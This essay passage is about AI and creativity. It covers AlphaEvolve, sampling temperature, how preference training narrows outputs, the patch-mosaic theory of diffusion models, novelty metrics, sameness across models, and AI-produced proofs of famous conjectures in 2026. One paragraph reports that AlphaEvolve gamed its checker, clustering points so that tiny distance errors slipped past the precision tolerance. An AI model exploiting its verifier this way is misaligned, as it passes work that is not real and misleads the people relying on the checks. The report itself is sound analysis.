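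DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, applies the method to longer programs and a wider range of problems. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* lists its uses, including scheduling work in data centres, simplifying circuits and speeding up the training of language models. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It sometimes matched the best known results and sometimes improved on them. In some cases it also turned results for particular numbers into a general formula. Other groups have since built their own versions, and *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites several of them.

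Terence Tao, one of Georgiev's co-authors, wrote that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at finding exploits in their checking code. One geometry problem required certain distances between points to be equal, and the checker accepted distances that agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, so the differences between the distances were too small for the checker to detect. Although the proposals came from a language model trained on human writing, the search rewarded the same kind of exploit as Krcah's toppling pole.

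People therefore still do much of the work. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's prompts as brief problem statements with no hints about how to solve them, but experts then check the numerical results and reconstruct missing arguments. Writing the checker can take longer than writing the prompt. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often realized what they had meant to ask for only after seeing AlphaEvolve's results.

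The method also works only where somebody can write a checker, a limit that *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) states explicitly. It suits algorithms and mathematical constructions much better than questions on which experts disagree about what a good answer would be. Even in mathematics, a checker of this kind answers only part of the question. It can quickly confirm that FunSearch's 512 points contain no three in a line, but showing that no such set of 513 points exists would require a proof.

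## How generative models produce new text and images, and how new these are

AlphaEvolve can try strange proposals because a checker scores every program its language models write. A chatbot asked for a poem usually has no such checker. It writes one poem, and any novelty in it comes from the model's probabilities and chance.

### From probabilities to words

The words and pieces of words that a language model puts together are called *tokens*. A setting called *temperature* changes the probabilities that weight the random choice of each token. At temperature *T*, a token whose original probability was *p*ᵢ gets the probability

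*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

where the sum runs over all the tokens.

Suppose a model has written "Time is a" and has only three options for the next word. At temperature 2, the program takes the square root of each option's probability, getting 0.84, 0.45 and 0.32, and divides each result by their total, 1.60. At temperature 0.5, it squares the probabilities instead.

| | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
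|---|---|---|---|
| "river" | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| "thief" | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| "weaver" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average surprisal of the chosen word | 0.70 bits | 1.16 bits | 1.57 bits |

The last row shows how improbable the chosen word is on average, measured by the original probabilities. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases this by about a third. But "river" remains the most likely word at every temperature and "weaver" the least likely, because temperature doesn't add options or change their order. It therefore can't help the model distinguish a fresh metaphor from a silly one.

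### Why improbable text is rarely original

Temperature also applies where only one token makes sense. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 and splits the other 0.01 evenly among a hundred wrong ones. At temperature 2, the chance of picking the right token falls to about 50 per cent, although each wrong token is still unlikely. A passage with many such errors soon stops making sense.

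Programs therefore often discard unlikely tokens before choosing. *Top-p* sampling at 0.9 keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.9, which leaves "river" and "thief" in the example at temperature 1. *Min-p* sampling at 0.1 drops every token less than a tenth as probable as the most likely one, which would remove all hundred wrong tokens. These filters prevent many errors, but they also select only by probability.

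Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, tried a more careful way of favouring the improbable. The program did not intervene where the model was confident, or where it was so uncertain that intervening would produce nonsense. In between, the program favoured tokens whose meaning was far from the recent text, but excluded very unlikely ones. The share of four-word sequences that did not occur in the model's training text roughly doubled, and long copied passages became a quarter as common. However, Ono Filho detected no improvement in the ideas, though the tests may have missed a small one. The tests used only *base models*, which are language models that have not yet had the extra training that turns them into chatbots.

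Ono Filho also cites a similar finding by Saakyan and colleagues, who collected 8,618 expert annotations. About 91 per cent of the expressions with the most unusual word sequences did not seem creative to the experts.

A much simpler change had a larger effect. Ono Filho had base models continue a story from a single sentence, such as one about a town with two clocks, and inserted a change of subject every few hundred tokens, for example "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,". Another model rated the resulting text 1.2 to 1.4 points more surprising, on a ten-point scale, than text produced by only discouraging repetition. But none of the streams was coherent as a whole document, because each read as a series of fresh starts.

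### How preference training narrows the range

To turn a base model into a chatbot, developers usually have people compare pairs of answers. A second network learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to give answers that this network scores highly. Developers commonly add a penalty for departing from the original model. In theory, the best trade-off multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(*r*/*β*), where *r* is its score and *β* is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

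This can turn a slight preference into a dominant one. Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of ten metaphors, and people like them almost equally, with nine scoring 1.0 and the tenth 1.3. If *β* is 0.1, the tenth becomes about 20 times as likely as each of the others, and its share rises from 10 per cent to 69 per cent. Raising the temperature to 2 would lower that share only to 33 per cent, and would also make errors more likely everywhere else.

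Robert Kirk and colleagues found such a narrowing in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024). Models trained on preferences gave much less varied answers than models that had only learned to imitate good examples, but they performed better on unfamiliar inputs. These models were small by today's standards. The formula suggests why the same pressure would apply to larger models, but developers can weaken it by changing the penalty or rewarding variety.

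Preference training is not the only cause of repetition. When Ono Filho forced base models to keep writing, they were producing loops, website footers or lists of exam answers within a few hundred tokens.

### Why an image model does not just copy

Most image generators are *diffusion models*. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures and a neural network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step it estimates the *score*, the direction to change each pixel to make the picture more probable.

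It is puzzling that this produces anything new. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from the fact that a network that did its training task perfectly would reproduce only its training pictures. Such a network would treat the noisy picture as a disguised training picture and work out how likely each one was to be underneath. The weight of each training picture is proportional to

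exp(−*d*² / 2*v*)

where *d* is the distance between the noisy picture and a faded copy of the training picture, and *v* is the variance of the noise at that stage.

Suppose there are only two training pictures, A and B, and *d*² is smaller by 1 for A. At the start, when *v* is about 1, A gets 62 per cent of the weight and B gets 38 per cent. By the time *v* is 0.1, the same difference gives A more than 99 per cent. Moving towards A also makes A an even likelier source, which pulls the picture further towards A until it is an exact copy.

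Kamb and Ganguli conclude that any originality in a diffusion model's output must come from failing at its training task. They found that the failures look like sensible pictures and not like a mess because of two limits of *convolutional networks*, a common type of network for images. The first is *locality*, which means that the network's change to each pixel depends only on the pixels around it. The second is *translation equivariance*, which means that the network applies the same rule everywhere, so shifting the input simply shifts the output.

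Kamb and Ganguli worked out mathematically the best score a network could compute under these limits. With equivariance alone, the network can produce only shifted copies of whole training pictures. With locality alone, different parts of the new picture can come from different training pictures, but each part has to stay in its original position. With both, a patch from anywhere in any training picture can end up anywhere in the new one. They call the result a *patch mosaic*. When the process finishes, each pixel has the colour at the centre of whichever training patch best matches its surroundings.

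Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. A model that learned these perfectly could produce only those two. A model limited to three-by-three patches can produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the same colour as most of the nine pixels in the patch centred on it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition. In a picture 32 pixels wide whose left and right edges join up, such stripes alone allow about 4.9 million patterns.

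### How well the theory predicts real pictures

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained networks, and compared the pictures that came out. The pictures were small and showed handwritten digits, clothes, common objects or faces. The median *r*² between the formula's pictures and the networks' was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and the type of picture, where 1 would be a perfect match. Kamb and Ganguli fitted only one quantity to the trained networks, the size of the patch at each stage.

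The theory even predicts some mistakes. Both the networks and the formula sometimes produced trousers with three legs. Late in the process, a network uses only what is within a few pixels of each point, so one part of the picture can start to become a leg without information about how many legs are elsewhere.

These pictures are new, but someone with the training pictures, the starting noise and the formula could predict roughly what each one will look like. This is unusual, because for most neural networks people can at best predict how often the outputs will have some property.

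The agreement is weaker for networks with *attention*, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. For one such network the median *r*² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the idea that the network only copies. Its pictures often looked like recognisable objects cut out of the mosaic. Many larger image generators use attention and also follow written prompts, so the theory explains only part of what they do.

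Researchers also disagree about where locality comes from. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov et al., 2025) attributes it to the pictures rather than the network's design. In most photographs, nearby pixels are much more useful for predicting a pixel than distant ones, so any good noise remover will learn to rely on them. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, reports strong evidence for this. When researchers changed the pixel statistics of the training pictures too slightly for anyone to see, the networks learned to use pixels in different places. In photographs of faces lined up in the same position, distant pixels are informative, and networks use them. According to the survey, the most accurate formula so far combines Kamb and Ganguli's score with locality calculated from the data.

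So the locality may be due more to the pictures than to the network, but a mosaic of local patches still explains much of the novelty. In Boden's terms, this is combinational creativity, although nothing in the process checks whether the combination has a point.

The amount of training data matters too. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) describes what happens when two networks train on sets of pictures that do not overlap. If the sets are small, each network may memorise its own. Once the sets are moderately large, the networks converge on the same model, and their outputs depend much less on any particular picture and much more on what the pictures have in common.

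Ren shows that, as with temperature, making pictures improbable is easy but not enough to produce coherent new ones. When Ren's program pushed handwritten digits away from every known digit, it produced broken shapes that the second network, the Appraiser, could not learn. When Ren added noise during generation instead, the diffusion model removed it and drew ordinary digits. Ren got coherent new characters only by rewarding pictures that were both unfamiliar and quick to learn.

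### Overlap with existing text

The most direct way to test whether a text is new is to search for its word sequences in other texts. Ximing Lu and colleagues did this in *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) with a measure called the Creativity Index. A program finds runs of at least *L* words that also occur in a huge collection of web text, and calculates the share of the text's words outside any such run. It then combines the results for several values of *L*.

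Suppose a 100-word passage contains two runs of words found on the web, one of eight words and one of five. When *L* is 5, both runs count, and 87 per cent of the words are new. When *L* is 6, 7 or 8, only the longer run counts, and 92 per cent are new. When *L* is 9 or more, neither run counts, and all the words are new. The average for *L* from 5 to 12 is about 95 per cent.

Professional authors scored 66.2 per cent higher on average than the language models, which were from the GPT-4 generation or earlier. Preference training lowered the models' scores by 30.1 per cent on average, which fits the narrowing that Kirk and colleagues found.

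The index works less well for ideas. A different team, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), calculated it for three kinds of text in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*. It was 0.72 for film plots by people and 0.53 for plots by language models. But it barely differed between unconventional solutions to practical problems (0.76) and conventional ones (0.75), and it was 0.71 for research papers whether a leading conference had accepted or rejected them. The choice of *L* values could also double the size of a difference.

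The index therefore measures copied wording. A low score is good evidence that a passage contains a lot of existing text, but an old idea in new words can score high. The 66 per cent gap also comes from older models and particular authors, so it does not show how large the gap is now.

### Do different models write the same thing?

A text can be free of copying and still be almost identical to what the same model produces for everyone else. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, each answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, 50 times per request. They compared the answers by meaning, using another network to turn each answer into a list of numbers. Identical answers have a similarity of 1, and answers to unrelated requests usually scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

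In 79 per cent of cases, the 50 answers from one model to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies, used several of the same phrases to describe a range of phone cases, including "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest that the companies may share sources of training data or train on text that other models wrote, but they could not check this.

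The outputs remained similar even when sampling was more random. At temperature 2 with min-p sampling, 61 per cent of the similarity scores were still above 0.8. This fits the metaphor example, in which "river" is still the most likely word at temperature 2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this. They point out that answers to the same request will resemble each other even if their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a format. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed clearly different ideas, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs were above 0.8. Similarities above 0.8 were two to three times as common in Jiang and colleagues' data, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the sameness. But nobody had given the requests to a comparable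 group of people, who may also repeat each other.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, in which Jiang and colleagues had asked models for a metaphor about time and described the answers as forming two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request 50 times with each of 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers and weavers in 13.6 per cent. There were many rarer comparisons, such as a train, a glacier and a calligrapher, but many of these came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once. Among the answers that gave a single metaphor, 85 per cent used a river.

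This corrects the description, but the main worry about this request remains, because newer models still usually compared time to a river. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and they found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. The models can evidently produce the rarer metaphors but seldom do unless asked.

Someone who asks only once cannot see the repetition. A writer who has never met the river metaphor may find it new and even surprising, although thousands of other people are receiving it too. A model can therefore help each person and still make their writing more alike.

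### Research ideas before and after the work

People often have to judge an idea before they know whether it works. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto studied such judgements in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. Of these, 49 wrote proposals and 79 reviewed proposals without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working inside a program that searched for papers, generated thousands of ideas and ranked them.

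The reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. They rated the model's ideas as slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to confirm that difference. The researchers may not have submitted their best ideas, since on average they ranked their submission around the middle of their own past ideas. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were distinct.

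For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three authors had 43 researchers each carry out one of the ideas, assigned at random. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the idea and wrote a short paper. Other researchers reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores, including those for novelty, fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. The model's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

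Originality requires value as well as novelty, and a proposal can look valuable because nobody has yet found its problems. Forty-three projects is a small sample, and the researchers who carried them out varied in skill, though assigning ideas at random reduces the effect of this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so neither study shows how good current models' ideas are. But the drop between the two studies is a reason to be cautious about any experiment that only rates proposals.

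### Newer comparisons with people

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared 100 short stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum with 20 written by each of five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. A group of 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without being told who had written them.

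The models' stories averaged 3.27 for overall creativity and people's averaged 3.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People's stories scored slightly higher for surprise, 3.20 against 3.07, but this could also be chance. The models scored higher on elaboration (richness of detail) and on authenticity, which the researchers defined as seeming to have a genuine and personal voice. Both of these advantages are uncertain, because one or two of eleven comparisons may look significant by chance.

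In this test, ordinary readers did not find stories by models from late 2025 less creative than stories by amateurs. Professional writers might have done better. Most of the readers were native Italian speakers, and the researchers offered every story in both Italian and English. A model translated the human stories, so anyone who read one in Italian read the model's wording. Participants saw and rated one story at a time, so their ratings don't show whether the models' stories resembled each other.

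Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025), in *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models*, tested smaller acts of creativity. They asked 24 students and 24 models to coin words and invent metaphors, such as "fur missiles" for angry small dogs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.52 and the students 0.48. Most of the models are now outdated. The students were working in a foreign language, and a program that uses GPT-4 scored the answers, so the models' small lead may partly reflect how that program scores. At the highest available temperature and top-p settings, two of four models scored higher and two scored lower.

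Dinu and colleagues also examined the answers and found that models more often used the existing rules of word formation in new ways, whereas students were more inclined to break the rules. This difference resembles Boden's distinction between exploring and transforming a style, but the analysis was short and done by hand.

### Can a program judge creativity?

Having people rate thousands of texts is slow and expensive, so many researchers use formulas or other language models instead. A popular formula is *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the power of a text's average surprisal in bits per token. A text that averages 3 bits per token has a perplexity of 8, as if each token had been picked at random from eight equally likely ones.

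Lu and colleagues found that perplexity could not reliably separate creative from uncreative texts. Film plots by people had an average perplexity of 7.03 and plots by models 7.36, with so much variation that the two groups largely overlapped. The researchers had labelled all the human plots creative and all the model plots uncreative, so this comparison tested whether perplexity could distinguish human from model authors. But perplexity also failed to separate unconventional solutions from conventional ones, which were not labelled according to author.

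Tutone and colleagues found almost no relationship between the formulas' scores and their readers' ratings. The Creativity Index had a rank correlation of 0.07 with rated creativity, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Stories with higher perplexity tended to get slightly lower ratings, perhaps because unpredictable writing is harder to follow.

Llama 3.3 70B, the model they used as a judge, did little better. It gave all 100 model-written stories full marks for creativity and originality, although readers thought them about as creative as the human ones. For the human stories, its surprise ratings had a correlation of 0.01 with the readers' ratings. Its highest correlation, 0.31, was for elaboration, which depends partly on visible features such as length and detail. It also tended to give lower ratings for surprise and originality to stories that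 were less predictable, as measured by its perplexity.

Llama 3.3 is older than the models that wrote the stories, and Tutone and colleagues did not test a stronger judge. A better model might agree more with people, but other studies found similar problems. When Lu and colleagues had the same judge rate a text three times, its ratings were consistent in only 40 per cent of cases. Their judge also preferred the human film plots, whereas Llama preferred the machine-written stories. Jiang and colleagues found that model judges matched human ratings less well when people disagreed with each other, as they often do about creative work.

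Even a recent language model can mistake repetition for surprise when it rates text. Ono Filho used Claude Opus 5 to rate passages from long stories, written by a language model, in which the same four changes of subject kept recurring. When the changes came at shorter intervals, 65 to 80 per cent of the passages that followed one were mostly word-for-word repeats of earlier text. Claude was given only the 600 tokens before each passage, so it often missed the repetition and gave high marks for surprise. A judge given the whole story could have caught the repeats.

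Some of the poor agreement may come from noise in the human ratings. Tutone and colleagues had only about two ratings per story, so one reader's taste could change a story's average a lot. Even an ideal judge would not have matched these averages closely. In the first study of research ideas, the expert reviewers agreed on which ideas were better only about 56 per cent of the time, while guessing would have given 50 per cent.

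## The AI-produced mathematical proofs of 2026

People often disagree about whether a story or a research idea is creative, but a computer can check whether a mathematical proof is correct. In 2026, language models began to settle famous conjectures. Mathematicians soon became confident that several of the proofs were correct, but they did not yet understand all of them and disagreed about how original the proofs were.

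The newsletter Understanding AI dates the first of these results to 20 May, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open for about 80 years. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a flat pattern can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI and Anthropic took on much more famous problems between September and November.

### Navier–Stokes in September

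The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Engineers use them every day, but mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite somewhere after a finite time. A much simpler equation shows how such a *blow-up* can happen. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square, its value after *t* seconds is 1/(1 − *t*). It reaches 2 after half a second and 10 after 0.9 seconds, and it becomes infinite as *t* approaches 1. In a fluid, viscosity evens out differences in speed, but it was not known whether it always does so fast enough to prevent a blow-up.

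In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and it set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. About 10,000 agents (copies of a model that carry out long tasks by themselves) worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. They produced around 130 billion tokens, or 13 million each on average, which would have cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

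On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution, with a 166-page paper and a version in Lean. The solution concerned a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force, which the official problem statement allows. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who had worked on the AlphaEvolve study, told NPR that the Lean code had compiled, meaning Lean had accepted every step. By 22 September, he said, mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct.

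But they had learned very little from it. Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper did not explain which parts were important, which were routine, or where else its ideas might be used. He thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting, but that for now "the paper doesn't teach us much". James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, had also found it very hard to get any human understanding from the proof. He was one of 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, who signed a statement on 11 September about the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI later set up a mathematics advisory group to help it review and present results, but gave the group no say in how fast the company pursued them.

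OpenAI's agents were also working on a problem that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had nearly solved with the help of AI tools, including OpenAI's chatbot. According to a blog post republished on bubbles.town, Buckmaster announced their progress hours before OpenAI announced its proof. He and Alpöge had proofs of three related results that Lean had checked, and were holding back a fourth until Lean finished checking it. Their work extended a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. The news agency AFP reported that OpenAI's agents had mainly followed the same two researchers.

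Buckmaster said that OpenAI had offered to make him an author of its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who worked for a rival. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher whom Buckmaster named, called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Buckmaster also believed that OpenAI, or its agents, had known more about his approach than the company admitted. He described his evidence as circumstantial. OpenAI denied using his and Alpöge's prompts or proofs in its search.

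Even OpenAI's account weakens the case for treating the result as an independent discovery. Someone who hears that a problem has been solved learns that a solution is attainable, which is valuable when the search costs millions of dollars. Boden had a similar doubt about the girl who compares sleep to knitting after an adult has been talking about related things. The rumour cannot have supplied the 166 pages, but the two sides dispute how much else the agents received.

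On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper with a stronger result, a blow-up in a fluid that starts out calm and has no outside force acting on it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported soon afterwards that the proof depended on a numerical certificate (a file of calculations) that the two had not yet released. Outsiders could not then fully check the stronger result.

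### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports 377 and Understanding AI reports 706, probably because they counted different things. The most important result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of a conjecture that Bernhard Riemann made in 1859.

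The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly prime numbers occur. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any number *x*. The error in this estimate depends on the *zeros* of the zeta function, which are the points where the function equals zero. Each zero is a complex number, so one can plot it on a graph, with its real part as the horizontal position and its imaginary part as the height. Apart from the trivial zeros at the negative even numbers, all the zeros lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that these other zeros all lie on the strip's middle line, where the real part is 1/2.

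Each zero adds a wave to the error. A zero with real part *b* adds a wave that grows roughly as fast as *x*ᵇ, so the zeros furthest to the right add the most error. Mathematicians had long known that there are no zeros near the right-hand edge of the strip, but the width of the region they could prove was free of zeros shrank towards nothing higher up. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that there is a fixed vertical line to the left of that edge with no zeros to its right at any height.

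If this *zero-free boundary* is at 7/8, for example, no zero lies more than seven eighths of the way across the strip. A boundary at 11/12 would be slightly weaker because it allows zeros farther across. The number of primes below 10²⁴⁰ has 238 digits. The table shows what different boundaries would imply for this number, ignoring some smaller factors in the error.

| No zeros to the right of | Largest possible error, roughly | Leading digits that the estimate gets right, roughly |
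|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (the Riemann hypothesis) | 10¹²⁰ | 117 |
| 7/8 | 10²¹⁰ | 27 |
| 11/12 | 10²²⁰ | 17 |

A boundary at 7/8 or 11/12 is much weaker than the full hypothesis, but many arguments about primes require only an error smaller than *x* by a factor of some fixed power of *x*. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that "the vast majority of consequences" of the Riemann hypothesis follow from the weaker version.

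OpenAI published a 199-page paper, again written by AI, about this proof. Unlike the Navier–Stokes paper, it could soon be partly understood. By 19 October Radziwiłł, Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology and other number theorists had worked through much of it and found that it relied partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Dunn had pioneered. It introduced no new concepts.

The other October results vary more. Neal McBurnett, a blogger, reports in *After the heroes* (2026) that he downloaded all the Lean proofs OpenAI provided and checked that they were internally consistent, but had not understood any of them. An AI-generated summary that *The Straits Times* printed with The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) says that some of the papers were later corrected or withdrawn, without giving a number. That would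 not be surprising in a release of this size, but it means each result needs its own check.

### The Riemann hypothesis in November

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He also claimed the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper, and said the written version was unreadable and ran to more than 250,000 pages. A few days later he admitted that the page count had been a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

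Alpöge chose the general approach, which adapted a method Sergei Stepanov found in 1969. Stepanov's method was a new way to prove a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers. It used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced that technique with a chain of transformations called *theta lifts*. He credits Claude with working out how long the chain should be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested the square root of *X*, a quantity in the argument.

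A drastically simplified calculation shows why the length matters. Each link in the chain adds the same gain, but the loss from controlling errors grows with the square of the length. Suppose a chain of *m* links proves that *m* × *E* is at most *x* + *m*², where *E* is the error in the estimate of the primes. Dividing by *m* shows that *E* is at most *x*/*m* + *m*. If *x* is a million, a chain of 10 links limits the error to 100,010, and so does a chain of 100,000 links. A chain of 1,000 links, the square root of a million, limits it to 2,000. This length gives the smallest limit, which is about the size that the Riemann hypothesis requires.

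This was one step in a very large argument and Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" toward the end. He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his account of them "might make zero sense". One specialist told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the Lean code was the only reason to take the note seriously.

People therefore began by checking the code. On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its main library of formal mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof. Their joint statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also certifies the formal wording of the hypothesis. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the checkers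 compiled all 175,187 files and found no unproven assumptions beyond the usual ones. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

On 25 November a team at Anthropic released a 76,000-line version, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Rubinstein has written an outline of this version and a longer guide to the original, but at the end of November mathematicians still did not fully understand the proof.

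They also had a rival draft to read, some 900 pages that Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released on the day of Alpöge's announcement. It came from almost twelve years of work without AI. According to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Brian Conrad of Stanford, Masullo's former supervisor, called the proof credible and without major gaps. Masullo said the draft was not fit for submission.

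The Clay Institute had not decided by December whether Alpöge could receive its prize. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

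### Familiar ideas or new ones?

Mathematicians were surprised that somebody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and so soon, but hardly any were surprised that it is true, because most had believed it for decades. Understanding AI reports that Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Expert forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, so for them such a solution had a surprisal of about 3.3 bits. The proof could also change what mathematicians believe about their own subject, depending on what kind of ideas it contains.

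Many had expected that proving the hypothesis would require new theory. Tao said in March that people prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure that "a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve them, or that someone must connect two previously unconnected areas. Creating new mathematics is closer to transforming a conceptual space, in Boden's terms, and connecting two areas resembles her combinational creativity.

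Mathematicians who examined the September and October results mostly found combinations of existing ideas. Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern University told AFP that the Navier–Stokes agents had followed an approach that people had developed over many years. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford said that AI was still not making "leaps of creativity that really involve creating new mathematics". In an article carried by the Hindustan Times, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that the quasi-Riemann proof used many things people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

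Others were impressed by the same proof even though its parts were old. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford considered it by far AI's most significant achievement in mathematics up to then. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said that a human who did it would have received "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked".

These judgements are compatible, because Abouzaid was asking whether machines had created new mathematics, while Kontorovich was judging how hard and important the result was. The quasi-Riemann proof also shows that combining existing concepts can be more than clever rearrangement, because specialists had wrongly believed that those concepts were not enough. The specialists' surprise is hard to reconcile with Wittgenstein's remark that people who are surprised by a proof have not understood it. Dunn had developed some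 of the techniques himself, and he still called the argument surprising after studying it.

The November proof may contain something newer. Keating thought at first glance that it used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof, and called it several orders of magnitude more shocking. This is the strongest statement so far in favour of new ideas, but ingredients that differ from October's may still be old. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist who studied an AI-produced breakdown of the code, wrote that it contained practically all the number theory of the past 50 years, in every branch. Tao took a similar preliminary view, that the proof drew on the full power of two large modern fields, the Langlands programme and arithmetic geometry.

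Maynard thought it too early to say how much of the proof was "a deep conceptual kind of theory-building breakthrough" and how much used existing techniques. Nobody has pointed to a new concept in it, but by the end of November few people had read far into its 17 million lines of code, where a new concept would be easy to miss. The evidence about the October proof is better, because specialists had looked through it for several weeks and recognised what they found.

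### What a Lean check guarantees

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language mixed with symbols and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. To *formalise* a proof is to write it out so completely that a computer can check every step. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) mentions the "de Bruijn factor", the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one, which can be very large. Until recently, formalising a major proof took a team of volunteers. Language models now do much of this work, which allowed OpenAI and Alpöge to publish such long formal proofs.

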